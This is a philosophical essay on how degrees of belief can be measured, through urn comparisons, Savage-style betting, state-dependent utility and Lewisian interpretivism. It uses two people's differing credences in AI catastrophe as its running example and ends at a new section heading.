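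So the difference between Ana and Ben reappears once they compare expected counts. Suppes and Zanotti call such comparisons natural, and they are when the counts are of holidaymakers, but it is hard to say what Ana would be comparing when the count is of nine copies of a single catastrophe. She would have to imagine one dial that will show 9 if there is a catastrophe and another that will show 1 if there is none, and ask herself which reading she expects to be higher on average. Someone who can answer that seems to be using a number already.

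### Comparing doom with a draw of balls

A random device is a more familiar way to provide the missing structure. De Finetti and Koopman both obtained unique numbers by assuming that the possibilities can be divided into as many equally likely events as one wants. In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage used a coin that the person considers fair over any number of tosses. But he defined comparisons of confidence by preferences between prizes, which brings back problems about what the prizes are worth. In a 1970 textbook, the statistician Morris DeGroot imagined a device that picks a number at random between 0 and 1. A person's probability for an event is then the number t for which she is as confident of the event as she is that the device will pick a number between 0 and t.

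Suppes worked out how closely a device with a limited number of outcomes can approximate a person's degrees of belief. If the device has n equally likely outcomes and the person's comparisons meet de Finetti's conditions, every other event either has the same probability as some set of outcomes or falls between two neighbouring multiples of 1/n. In the second case, those two multiples are the event's lower and upper probabilities.

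Imagine an urn with 100 balls, from which someone is about to draw one. Ana judges doom likelier than the drawing of one of 9 marked balls, and less likely than the drawing of one of 11. If she is equally confident of every ball, the two draws have probabilities of 9/100 and 11/100, so

0.09 < Cr(doom) < 0.11.

Asking her about 10 marked balls would narrow the range. If she thinks doom is more likely than drawing one of them, her credence is between 0.10 and 0.11. If she thinks it is less likely, her credence is between 0.09 and 0.10. If she is equally confident of both, it is exactly 0.10.

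An urn of 100 balls is too small to measure Ben's credence precisely. Even when only one ball is marked, he is less confident of doom than of drawing it, which shows only that his credence is below 0.01. With 10,000 balls, he might be more confident of doom than of drawing a marked ball when 9 are marked, and less confident when 11 are. His credence would then lie between 0.0009 and 0.0011. But the smaller urn still distinguishes him from Ana. When 5 of its balls are marked, she is more confident of doom than of drawing a marked ball, and he is less confident.

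Nobody has promised Ana or Ben anything, so their disagreement no longer depends on a ticket that nobody could cash. Unlike the test with the precaution, the method also doesn't require knowing how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

The method assumes that Ana can make the comparisons. Konek gives the example of someone asked whether it is likelier that copper will cost more than £2 a pound in 2025 or that nickel will cost more than £3. He has no opinion, which is not the same as being equally confident of both. Marking one more ball can show the difference. If Ana were exactly as confident of doom as of drawing one of 10 marked balls, she should find the draw likelier once an eleventh is marked. If she still can't say which is likelier, she had no opinion in the first place. She may be sure only that doom is likelier than drawing one of 4 marked balls and less likely than drawing one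 of 25. Her comparisons then fit every value between 0.04 and 0.25. This gives a range instead of a single number, but it still puts her well above Ben.

Suppes doubted how far anyone should push such questions. He describes a patient deciding whether to have major surgery, and finds it psychologically unrealistic that thinking about a series of coin tosses would help. Rationality doesn't require a person to have a suitable coin or urn in mind, so the device is an assumption about her surroundings. Suppes also suspected that people construct a belief in response to a question, and that small changes in the situation alter the result. If so, Ana might place doom between 9 and 11 balls today, and between 6 and 8 if asked differently. But Ibeling and colleagues mention that comparative judgements appear more reliable and more stable over time than numerical estimates. This makes the urn a better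 instrument than asking Ana for a percentage, though she may not have had an opinion as precise as one ball in a hundred before she heard the question.

Her comparisons must also be consistent. If she places doom above 9 marked balls, she must place it above 8. If she matches doom with 10 balls, de Finetti's conditions require her to match the absence of doom with the other 90. If she matches the absence of doom with 80 instead, no probability function fits her comparisons. Doom includes both extinction and permanent disempowerment, so she can also check her figure for doom against her comparisons for each. Suppose she matches extinction with 6 balls, and disempowerment without extinction with another 6. She must then match doom with 12, so her figure of 10 percent is inconsistent with her own comparisons.

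## When the event changes what money is worth (1954 to 2017)

Ana can say that she finds doom more likely than drawing one of nine marked balls, but she might not act on what she says. Economists therefore usually infer beliefs from people's preferences between options. They still follow Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

### Savage's definition

Suppose a woman can choose between a free dinner if it rains tomorrow and a free dinner if her train is late. She gets nothing if the event she picks doesn't happen. If she picks rain, then by Savage's definition she thinks rain is more likely than a late train. More generally, let x be a prize she prefers to another prize, y. She thinks event E is more likely than event F if she prefers "x if E happens, y if it doesn't" to "x if F happens, y if it doesn't".

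The definition works only if she would pick the same event whatever the prize. If she chose rain as the event that wins her a dinner but the late train as the event that wins her a holiday, the definition would imply that she finds each event more likely than the other. Savage ruled this out with one postulate. Another requires that if she prefers x to y in general, she also prefers x to y supposing that E has happened, unless she treats E as impossible.

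He then proved a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described by a probability function. In Savage's version, the person maximises expected utility, and only one probability function fits her preferences. The theorem allows for the declining value of money, as Ramsey's utility scale did. But it assigns utilities to prizes alone, so a prize must be worth the same whatever happens.

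Many prizes are worth more or less depending on which event happens, which economists call state-dependent utility. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, give the example of someone strolling in a park who would rather carry an umbrella if it rains and would rather not if it is sunny. If the prize for a bet were an umbrella, she might well bet on rain even if she expected sunshine.

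### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

The mathematician Robert Aumann put a harder case to Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze printed in a book of essays in 1987. A man's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either kill her or cure her. Suppose he thinks the two outcomes equally likely, and someone lets him choose which one will win him $100. He may well choose her survival, because he would get little pleasure from the money without her. By Savage's definition, that choice means he thinks she is more likely to live than to die.

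According to *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015), Savage replied that the prizes in such cases are misdescribed. One option could bring the husband "$100 and my wife is alive", and the other "$100 and my wife is dead". These are different outcomes with different utilities, even though the sum of money is the same.

This is a sensible account of what the husband cares about, but the definition requires a prize that could follow either event. If the prize is "$100 and my wife is alive", he has to imagine receiving it after the operation has killed her. In Ana's case, the prize for being right about extinction would have to be something like "a dollar, and humanity is still here". Baccelli also objects that the reply makes state-dependent utility impossible by definition, although insurance economists routinely study it, commonly assuming, for instance, that the value of money depends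 on a person's health.

### Four husbands

Baccelli distinguishes four problems by imagining four ways the husband might react to his wife's death. In each version, $x is worth x units to him if she lives.

| Husband | Value of $x if she dies | His credence that she will die | What his bets imply by Savage's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent ranking of events |
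| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | The probability of her death is 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | The probability of her death is 1/3 |

The cautious husband would avoid risks without his wife's support. Compare a ticket on her death with a ticket that pays if she lives and someone also draws one particular ball from an urn of five. The second event has a probability of 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10. If the prize is $100, the ticket on the ball is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 units to him, and the ticket on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. If the prize is $9, the ticket on the ball is worth 0.9 units and the ticket on her death 1.5. His preference between the events therefore depends on the size of the prize. (Karni and Schmeidler get the same reversal from life insurance, by assuming that people cope better with random losses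 while they are alive.)

If his wife died, the ascetic husband would give up worldly things and regard money as a burden. A dollar paid only if she dies has an expected value to him of 1/3 × (−1) = −1/3. He would prefer a dollar paid only if something impossible happens, because its expected value is 0.

Both men break one of Savage's postulates, so an observer who checked enough of their choices would notice the problem. The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy every postulate, but the probability function derived from their bets does not match their credences.

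Nothing would matter to the devastated husband after his wife's death, so he would pay nothing for a ticket that pays out if she dies. Baccelli supposes that he is a surgeon, and that his wife wants his expert opinion before she decides whether to have the operation. A decision theorist who inferred that opinion from his bets would tell her he is certain she will survive, when in fact he thinks she has an even chance. Defenders of the betting interpretation would find it hard to insist that he really is certain, since he might be lying awake with worry.

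If his wife died, the downhearted husband would carry on but enjoy everything half as much. He gives her survival a probability of 1/2, so a dollar paid if she survives is worth 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 to him, and a dollar paid if she dies is worth 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Savage's method attributes all of this two-to-one difference to his beliefs, and so gives her survival a probability of 2/3.

### Why choices cannot separate credence from utility

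The downhearted husband's case is an instance of a general result, for which Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, gives a short proof. Let p(s) be a person's credence in each possible state s, u her utility function, and f(s) the outcome of an option f in that state. The option's expected utility is the sum of p(s) × u(f(s)) over all states. Now take any other probability function q, and suppose for simplicity that neither p nor q gives any state a probability of zero. For every state,

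p(s) × u(f(s)) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(f(s)).

On the right, q(s) replaces the credence p(s), and the utility in each state is multiplied by p(s)/q(s) to compensate. Every option keeps the same expected utility, so the person makes the same choices.

Someone with Ben's credence could therefore match all of Ana's choices, not just her sacrifice for a precaution. Suppose for now that the catastrophe would leave survivors, and that Ana is deciding whether to stock a shelter. She would gain 50 units from it in a catastrophe and lose 4 units otherwise. Its expected value is 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4, so she stocks it. Now imagine a woman whose credence in catastrophe is only 0.001, but for whom everything that happens in a catastrophe matters 100 times as much, and everything that happens otherwise matters 0.9/0.999 times as much. She would gain 5,000 units from the shelter in a catastrophe and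 lose about 3.604 units otherwise. The expected value is 0.001 × 5,000 − 0.999 × 3.604, which is again about 1.4. The two women would also agree about every other option that leaves the risk itself unchanged.

Since q can be almost anything, an observer could describe everybody as having the same credences and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to utilities. The observer can conclude only one thing about a person's beliefs with confidence, which is that she gives a credence above zero to any state in which she cares which prize she gets. The converse does not hold. Baccelli points out that a state affects choices in the same way whether it has zero probability or all prizes in it are equally good, as with the devastated husband.

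Savage's theorem is still correct. It picks out a unique probability function among the descriptions of a person's preferences that give each prize the same utility in every state. But no choice between bets can show whether the prizes really have the same utility for that person in every state.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 how easily the assumption can mislead, using an example about exchange rates. Suppose a dollar will soon be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. A woman is indifferent between three tickets, one for each rate, that pay a dollar if that rate comes about. If a dollar is worth the same to her at every rate, her credence in each rate is 1/3. But the same tickets pay 100, 125 and 150 yen respectively. If a yen is worth the same to her at every rate, and twice as many yen are worth twice as much, her credences must satisfy

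100 × p₁ = 125 × p₂ = 150 × p₃,

which makes them 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37, or about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. Perhaps dollars are the better yardstick if she shops in New York and yen if she shops in Tokyo, but her bets would be the same in both cities.

### Degrees of belief that are not probabilities

In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda showed that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the rules of probability. Take a probability function p and define

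b(A) = 9 × p(A) + 1.

These numbers run from 1 for a contradiction to 10 for a certainty. Ana's number for doom is 1.9 and her number for no doom is 9.1. They add up to 11, but "doom or no doom" gets only 10, so b violates the addition rule. Suppose she ranks options by adding up (b(s) − 1) × u(f(s)) over the states. Because b(s) − 1 is 9 × p(s), every total is nine times the option's expected utility, and the ranking is the same as before.

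A representation theorem proves only that an observer can describe the person as having probabilities and maximising expected utility. Zynda's description fits her choices equally well, so anyone who wants to derive probabilism from the theorem needs something else to show that her actual degrees of belief are probabilities.

Zynda's result seems to threaten the distinction between Ana and Ben less than the rescaling of utilities does. On his scale Ana is at 1.9 and Ben at 1.009, so she is still more confident of doom. His change of scale preserves the order of a person's confidence in different events, whereas rescaling the utilities can change which of two events she finds more likely. The downhearted husband's bets fit equal credences in his wife's survival and death, but they also fit a credence in her survival twice as high as in her death. These surely describe different states of mind.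 *Realism and representations in decision theory* likewise holds that several kinds of representation, including non-additive and state-dependent ones, determine the same preferences without all being psychologically equivalent.

### Imaginary lotteries

One response is to stop separating credences from utilities, since the products p(s) × u(f(s)) are enough to predict much of what economists want to predict. Alternatively, economists can choose a convenient probability function without treating it as a belief. Karni and Schmeidler do this in their 1991 paper to preserve Kenneth Arrow's theorem that investors who dislike risk will still put some money into a risky asset if its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. When utility depends on the state, it is unclear which probabilities to use in calculating the expected return. They choose the probabilities that give an extra dollar,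 at the investor's present wealth, the same utility in every state. The theorem then holds again, but they stress that these probabilities need not represent the investor's beliefs. For the downhearted husband, the probabilities would be 2/3 and 1/3, as in Savage's method.

To recover a person's credences, an observer needs information about utilities that does not depend on those credences. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, proposed getting it from imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities. For example, a football fan can watch a match in an open stadium or on television. Told to suppose that the chance of rain is 15 percent, he compares two lotteries. One gives him a 15 percent chance of sitting in the stadium in the rain and an 85 percent chance of sitting there in good weather. The other has the same chances of rain and good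 weather, but he watches at home. His own opinion about the weather does not affect this comparison, so his answer reflects only how much he values the outcomes.

The method has three steps, which the downhearted husband can illustrate:

1. Use his ordinary bets to find the product of credence and utility in each state. A dollar if his wife lives counts for twice as much with him as a dollar if she dies.
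2. Use imaginary lotteries to find the utilities. When he supposes that her chances are even, a dollar if she lives still counts for twice as much.
3. Divide the products by the utilities. The value of money accounts for the whole two-to-one difference, so his credences are equal, at 1/2 each.

The division makes sense only if the two sets of preferences are consistent. Karni and Schmeidler therefore require him to rank the prizes within any one state the same way in both sets, except in states he treats as impossible.

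Which lotteries he has to compare also matters. Edi Karni and Philippe Mongin examined two versions of the method in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000). One version, which Karni and Schmeidler published with Karl Vind in 1983, uses a single, arbitrarily chosen set of stated probabilities and does not guarantee a unique answer. The earlier version guarantees a unique answer but requires people to compare lotteries whose stated probabilities differ. Karni and Mongin argue that the earlier version's results represent a person's beliefs even where they differ from those of the classic method that Aumann developed with Frank Anscombe, which is closely related to Savage's method.

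These comparisons can be strange. The football fan has to rank sitting in the stadium in the rain against sitting at home while the sun shines, although he can't choose the weather. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine actually facing this choice, but they think people can make the comparison anyway. The husband might have to rank "$100 and my wife is alive" against "nothing and my wife is dead". Most people would find that easy, yet Baccelli calls such a choice impossible, because it would require both her survival and her death to be certain.

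Baccelli concludes from this that any complete solution must use preferences that no choice could reveal, at least when the person cannot influence the event. Economists would then have to give up either identifying beliefs or the rule that all evidence about preferences must come from choices. The argument is very strong for the devastated and downhearted husbands, since even Savage's defenders accept that no choice could settle which description is right. It is weaker for the cautious and ascetic husbands, because Baccelli says only that a solution from choices alone seems unlikely in their case. The conclusion also removes much of the reason for preferring bets to direct questions. If an observer has to take the husband's word about impossible choices, she could just as well ask him whether he is more confident that his wife will survive than that he will draw a red ball.

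Imaginary lotteries don't fully solve the problem of the devastated husband. They can show that he ignores money in the event of his wife's death because it would be useless to him, not because he thinks she cannot die. But they don't show how likely he thinks her death is. Every prize has the same utility for him if she dies, so the product of that utility and his credence is also the same for every prize, and comparing prizes can't reveal his credence.

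### Betting on extinction

If the catastrophe is extinction, Ana is in the same position as the devastated husband. Suppose money is worthless after extinction, and a dollar she receives later, if humanity survives, is worth as much to her as a dollar she spends today. Each ticket pays one dollar if it wins. Her credence in extinction is p = 0.1.

Money would be worthless to Ana after doom, so she would pay nothing for a ticket on doom and would sell one for any positive price she could benefit from. Her betting rate on doom is therefore 0 whatever p is.

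Her betting rate on survival depends on when she would otherwise spend the ticket money. Suppose the ticket costs r dollars and she would have spent that money on a meal this week. If she buys the ticket, she gives up r units of value whether or not doom comes later. In return she gets a 0.9 chance of a dollar she can use, so she breaks even when r = 0.9.

Now say that the price comes out of savings she will not touch until the question is settled. If doom comes, she loses nothing by having bought the ticket, because the savings would have been useless anyway. If humanity survives, she gains 1 − r. The expected gain is

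0.9 × (1 − r) + 0.1 × 0,

which is positive for every price below a dollar. She breaks even only when r = 1. Replacing 0.9 with Ben's 0.999 changes the size of the expected gain but not the price at which it reaches zero.

| | Rate on doom | Rate on survival | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, money enjoyed now | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ben, money enjoyed now | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Ana, money matters only later | 0 | 1 | 1 |
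| Ben, money matters only later | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When money can be enjoyed now, Ana's rates add up to only 0.9, although her credences still add up to 1. De Finetti would have advised an opponent to buy both tickets from her for 90 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens. But if doom happens, the opponent's dollar is worthless too, so buying both tickets doesn't guarantee a profit in anything worth having.

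When money matters only later, the rates look more like probabilities because they add up to 1, but p still can't be inferred from them. Savage's method would give both Ana and Ben a credence of 0 in doom. Imaginary lotteries would not recover p from their bets either, for the same reason they fail with the devastated husband.

Most money probably lies between these extremes. Let k be the share of a dollar's value that Ana would enjoy before a catastrophe, if she kept the dollar. Her rate on survival is then

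r = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + p × k).

With k = 1 this gives 0.9, and with k = 0 it gives 1. With k = 0.5 it gives about 0.947, the same rate as for someone who enjoys all her money now and whose credence in doom is only about 0.053.

Impatience makes the prices even harder to interpret. If Ana spends her money now and a later dollar is worth only half as much to her even if humanity survives, she will pay 45 cents for the ticket on survival. Ben will pay about the same if a later dollar is worth 45 cents to him. A bond that pays a dollar whatever happens would not separate impatience from fear, because each would pay the same for it as for the ticket.

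Karni keeps a version of Borel's restriction, allowing a model of decisions to contain only states that independent observers could agree they had observed. This excludes extinction but not survival, and a ticket on survival can pay as long as observers can agree that survival occurred.

"No bet could express it" is therefore true of Ana's credence exactly when nothing she could stake or win would matter to her if doom comes, either before or after it. That is the case if her money matters only later, but not if she can enjoy some of it now, because her price for a ticket on survival then varies with p. To work out p from that price, an observer would still need to know what money is worth to her now and later, and the rescaling proof shows that her bets alone cannot settle this. A wager paid in advance and repaid on survival uses the money she can enjoy now. If Ben gave Ana $100 to spend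 today, and later dollars were worth as much to both of them as present ones, each would expect to gain from any agreed repayment between $100.11 and $111.11.

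## Credence as the best interpretation of a person (1974 to the present)

We can't tell from Ana's bets how much of her price for a ticket on survival comes from her beliefs and how much from her values. But her bets are a small part of what there is to know about her, which also includes what she has read and talked about, the job she chose and her saving for old age. Interpretivists hold that her credences are the ones that the best overall interpretation assigns her, and that this interpretation must make sense of her whole life.

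### Lewis and Karl

The American philosopher David Lewis gave the view a classic statement in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him and what the particles in his body are doing. She doesn't yet know what he believes, what he wants or what his words mean. She has to work all this out, including how strongly he believes each thing, from the physical facts.

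Lewis imagined the all-knowing interpreter to ask "how do the facts determine these facts?", not as a method anyone could follow. He assumed that the physical facts determine the mental ones as far as anything does, so two physically identical Karls could not have different beliefs. If he was right, Ana and Ben must differ physically in some way that accounts for their different credences, but they need not bet differently.

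Lewis linked the physical facts to the mental ones through the common-sense theory that everyone uses to understand other people. On this theory, for instance, someone who wants milk and thinks there is some in the fridge will tend to go to the fridge. Something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires if it more or less fits the theory. Lewis drew six principles from it, four of them mainly about language. The other two do most of the work for credences:

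- Rationalization: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, raising it should have at least as much expected utility, by his own beliefs and desires, as anything else he could have done.
- Charity: Karl should believe what he ought to believe and want what he ought to want.

Lewis thought it more charitable to give Karl the mistakes the interpreter would have made with his evidence than simply to give him her own beliefs. A common inductive method, a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, should lead from the interpreter's evidence to roughly her beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Lewis requires only a rough match because upbringing also matters. For example, Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation.

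Lewis developed these ideas in conversation with Donald Davidson. Davidson started from the sentences a speaker believes in their own language, then worked out at the same time what those sentences mean and how to state the same beliefs in the interpreter's language. If a stranger says "Es regnet" only when it is raining, an interpreter who assumes the stranger is usually right will take the words to mean that it is raining. Lewis thought this method relied too much on language and not enough on people's other behavior.

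Patrick Maher applied interpretation directly to probabilities in 1993. He held that an attribution of probabilities and utilities is correct if it is part of an overall interpretation that makes good enough sense of the person's preferences, and better sense than any rival. For example, suppose a gambler prefers a bet on red to the same bet on black after five blacks in a row. He may think the colours are equally likely but expect to enjoy money won on red more, or he may think red is "due". The second interpretation attributes the gambler's fallacy to him, but it is the better one if he also bets against runs of heads and tells his friends that luck evens out.

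### What Karl would do

Lewis's 1974 version of rationalization covers only what Karl actually does. Elliott shows in *Radical Misinterpretation* that this leaves out too much. Karl may fear clowns all his life without ever running away from one, because the circus never comes to town. His fear consists partly in what he would do if it came.

In 1983 Lewis changed the principle to cover what a person would do after any possible course of evidence. Let P be a probability function and U a utility function. After evidence e, the interpretation gives the person the credences P(A | e), their earlier credences conditional on e. P and U fit the person if, for every e, the person would then do whatever has the highest expected utility according to these new credences and U.

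This gives an interpreter far more evidence than bets do, but it doesn't rule out the rescaled utilities that let someone with Ben's credence match Ana's choices. Ana stocks her shelter because she would gain 50 units from it in a catastrophe and lose 4 otherwise. Stocking it is worthwhile if the odds of catastrophe are above 4/50 = 0.08, and her odds are 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. Suppose she hears reassuring news that is 0.72 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. This multiplies her odds by 0.72, which lowers them to 0.08, and she no longer cares whether she stocks the shelter. A woman with Ben's credence of 0.001 would match her if she stood to gain 5,000 units in a catastrophe and lose about 3.604 otherwise. The same news lowers this woman's odds from 1/999 to about 0.00072. Multiplied by 5,000, that is about 3.6, which matches her possible loss, so she stops caring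 at the same point as Ana.

Lewis expected this kind of trouble. Elliott quotes him as saying that fit with behaviour and evidence leaves a person's attitudes badly underdetermined. He therefore added a presumption in favour of attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life. The presumption covers basic desires as well as beliefs, and Lewis thought a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. An interpreter can use the presumption to reject the rescaled utilities, because it would be odd for a woman with an ordinary life to care a hundred times as much as Ana about everything that happens in a catastrophe, including the taste of the tinned soup.

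Lewis's other revision was to allow that what a person believes may depend on what their internal states do in most people. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. One of its hardware states counts as having a certain number stored in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. A defective machine in that state still has the number in register 17, even if the state does something else in it. Likewise, Karl might believe himself a fool because he is in a state that plays the role of that belief in most human beings, even if nothing he does suggests it. A person could then have credences that none of their own choices could express. This might even be true of an imaginary monk who has no preferences at all.

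But identifying a mental state by its usual role has odd results. The philosopher Adam Pautz imagines Sally, who has a brain state that has always accompanied seeing lions and running away. One day a pebble causes the state, and she reaches for the pebble. If the state's usual role determines what she believes, she secretly believes for a moment that a lion is present. Pautz finds this absurd, which seems right. He aims the example at a later theory based on one person's history, but it works equally well against Lewis's appeal to other people.

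### Interpreting Ana

An interpreter can use the principle of charity to identify a credence that no bet on the event would reveal. The devastated surgeon would pay nothing for a bet that pays out if his wife dies, however likely he thinks her death is. But suppose he has seen the records of a thousand similar operations, and half of the patients died. If we interpreted him as certain that she will survive, we would have to assume he was ignoring those records, so the best interpretation gives him a credence of about 1/2 that she will die.

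Ana's evidence is less decisive because it contains no record of past catastrophes of this kind. Suppose she has followed AI research for years and knows that the researchers' median answer was 5 percent and that their answers ranged widely. Charity then counts against attributing to her a credence of zero or near 1, but someone with her evidence could reasonably have a credence of 0.03 or 0.2.

If Ben has read the same things as Ana, charity may even make it harder to tell them apart, because a common inductive method should lead both to roughly the same credence. The interpreter must then find the difference in how they behave or in how they learned to weigh evidence. Ben may have learned to distrust long chains of argument during his years in engineering, for example, while Ana's training in mathematics taught her to follow them. Lewis's word "approximately" allows for such differences,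 but he doesn't specify how large they can be.

Her savings are little evidence of her credence. If her 10 percent is spread evenly over the century, the risk before she retires in 30 years is only about 3 percent. That should affect her saving about as much as earning a tenth of a percentage point less interest a year. Even if she saves much less than Ben, impatience is a more likely explanation.

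Ana's career is better evidence, especially given Lewis's 1983 revision. Suppose she left a bank for a lower-paid job monitoring AI companies. She might just prefer her new colleagues, but if she would return to the bank on learning that the danger had passed, she probably took the job because of the danger.

Her campaigning can put rough bounds on her credence. Again, let a catastrophe have utility 0 for her and a safe future 1,000. Suppose she believes a campaign will remove a twentieth of the risk if she joins it, and will otherwise fail. If her credence is p, joining is worth 1,000 × p/20 = 50p units to her. She joins, giving up weekends worth 2 units, so p is above 0.04. She declines to campaign full time, which she thinks would remove another twentieth of the original risk but would require her to give up 10 more units, so p is below 0.2. Ben would gain only 0.05 units from joining,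 and he stays at home.

These bounds depend on Ana's utilities. If a safe future were worth 2,000 units to her and her other values were the same, the bounds would be 0.02 and 0.1. The interpreter can narrow down her utilities by looking at what else she does for future generations, and by presuming that she cares about them roughly as much as similar people do.

Finally, Ana says "10 percent". On the method Lewis favoured, the interpreter first treats this as more behaviour to explain, and works out what the words mean later. But Lewis also wanted the interpreter to assign meanings by reasonably simple and uniform rules. Suppose Ana also says "10 percent" about late trains and summer frosts, and pays about 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Unless she has some reason to exaggerate about AI, it would be strange to read the phrase as a credence of 0.1 for trains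 but 0.001 for AI. Her bets on trains therefore help the interpreter understand what she says about AI, where her bets reveal nothing.

### Objections and replies

In 2007 the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raised several objections to interpretivism. One is that interpreters disagree about what a person's evidence supports. A pessimist about AI might think that Ana's evidence supports a credence of 0.3, and an optimist that it supports 0.01. Charity would then lead them to attribute different credences to Ana, although the facts about her are the same.

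Elliott reads Lewis as using interpretation only to present his theory. On this reading, Lewis held that beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour, and he used the interpreter's principles to describe what those states normally do in human beings. Elliott contrasts this with Davidson, for whom having certain beliefs seems to consist in being correctly interpreted as having them. If Elliott is right, Lewis was a functionalist, and Ana's credence does not depend on how anyone interprets her.

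But the reply doesn't entirely remove the disagreement, because Lewis still needed a standard for which beliefs are reasonable. In 1974 he accepted that the standard would be our own opinion, and asked whether we should prefer "an opinion we don't hold". That is a fair answer when people broadly agree about what evidence supports, as they do with the surgeon's records. But much of the dispute about AI is over what the evidence supports.

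Eriksson and Hájek also object that the account uses the notion it is supposed to explain. Under Rationalization, the interpreter looks for credences that make sense of Karl's actions, so it seems she must already know what credences are. Lewis's reply is to define the mental states together. Nobody can explain what a king is in chess without mentioning the other pieces, but the rules explain all the pieces at once. In the same way, common-sense psychology describes how beliefs, desires, experiences and intentions affect each other, and how they connect to the senses and to bodily movements. The physical states that come closest to fitting the whole description are the beliefs, desires and so on. This answers the objection, provided the description is detailed enough to pick out degrees of belief and not just beliefs.

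Another objection is that interpretivism seems to rule out incoherent credences. Suppose Ana matches extinction with 6 balls out of 100, disempowerment without extinction also with 6, and doom as a whole with 10. An interpreter who assigned Ana the most rational credences possible would adjust these numbers until they added up. But people do make such mistakes, and it would be odd for a theory of belief to imply that they can't.

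Elliott replies that Lewis never told the interpreter to maximise rationality. Common sense leads us to expect people to be rational enough to make sense, but also to make mistakes. The best interpretation can therefore give Ana credences of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.10 if these best explain what she says and does. This is a good reply, but Lewis's exact statement of fit uses a probability function, which cannot represent Ana's mistake, and he offered no equally exact rule for choosing between imperfect interpretations.

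### Williams's version

Robert Williams gives the most developed recent defence of interpretivism in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021). He explains representation in layers. A thermostat's sensor represents the temperature because its function is to respond to it, and human perception works similarly. The correct interpretation of a person's beliefs and desires, the next layer, is the one that makes the person most rational, given what they perceive and how they tend to act. Language gets its meaning from these beliefs and desires through conventions.

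In Pautz's example of the middle layer, someone throws a rock at Sally. She ducks, presumably because she thinks the rock is coming towards her and doesn't want to be hit. But ducking would also make sense if she wanted to be hit, thought the rock was flying away from her, and believed that moving would magically make it turn round. Those attitudes are consistent with each other, but Sally has no reason to hold them. Williams therefore requires the interpretation to make people responsive to reasons as well as consistent. The same requirement rules out a perverse interpretation of Ana, on which she wants extinction and campaigns for AI regulation because she thinks regulation will cause it.

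Williams answers the problem of disagreeing interpreters by taking it as a basic fact which beliefs a person's evidence justifies, whatever anyone thinks. The pessimist and the optimist may disagree about what Ana's evidence supports, but at most one of them is right. However, this assumes facts about justification that physical facts may not explain. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, objects that a physical explanation of belief would then require a physical explanation of rationality, which may not exist.

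Chalmers also doubts that reasonableness helps to determine what people believe. We can easily imagine someone who is completely amoral or never learns from experience, and say what they believe, but it is much harder to imagine someone who rejects the simplest deductions. Chalmers concludes that consistency matters far more than good inductive reasoning. This is a serious problem for using charity to find Ana's credence, because a credence of 0.001 would be as consistent as one of 0.1. The point is weaker against Lewis, though, who treated reasonableness as a presumption that other facts could override. Someone who never learns from experience behaves oddly in many other ways, which can override the presumption, but Ana's behavior gives no such reason to override it.

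Williams also required each belief to correspond to a separate inner state. This rules out Blockhead, an imaginary robot that behaves like a person by looking up every response in a huge table. Pautz objects that the requirement would also rule out a conscious person whose brain stored all her beliefs together in one network. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) accepts that such a person could have beliefs and that the requirement needs reworking, but still denies that anything running on a lookup table would have beliefs.

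### Ten percent or a range

Eriksson and Hájek also object that several imperfect interpretations may be equally good. One might give Ana a credence of 0.08 and slightly more concern for future generations, while another gives her a credence of 0.12 and slightly less concern. Lewis accepted in the postscripts that a person's attitudes would then be indeterminate wherever the best interpretations conflict. One option he suggested was attributing to the person only what those interpretations agree on.

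Philosophers often represent such a state of mind by a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members' opinions together represent the person's beliefs. If the probabilities that Ana's committee members give to doom range from 0.07 to 0.13, she is more confident of doom than of drawing a marked ball from an urn in which 5 of the 100 balls are marked. But if 10 are marked, there is no fact about whether she is more confident of doom than of drawing a marked ball.

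Lewis hoped the constraints would rule out conflicting interpretations. He wrote that if two such interpretations ever met all the known constraints perfectly, this would prove that some constraint was still missing. But nobody's life fits the constraints perfectly, and Lewis granted that different compromises between them could be equally good. According to Elliott, he also thought it unrealistic to describe people's degrees of belief by exact real numbers.

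Assigning Ana a credence of exactly 10 percent would require equally exact evidence from her life. Her savings, career and campaigning are too imprecise to provide it. Her words are more precise, but people like round numbers, and she might say "10 percent" for anything from 7 to 13. If she consistently matched doom with exactly 10 balls, however anyone phrased the question, the best interpretation would have to reflect that precision. If her answers vary from day to day, it would assign her a range. That is probably the case for most people who state a p(doom). But Ana's range need not include Ben's 0.1 percent, which would leave both her campaigning and her use of "10 percent" unexplained.

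## Hypothetical bets and the conditional fallacy (1978 to 2014)

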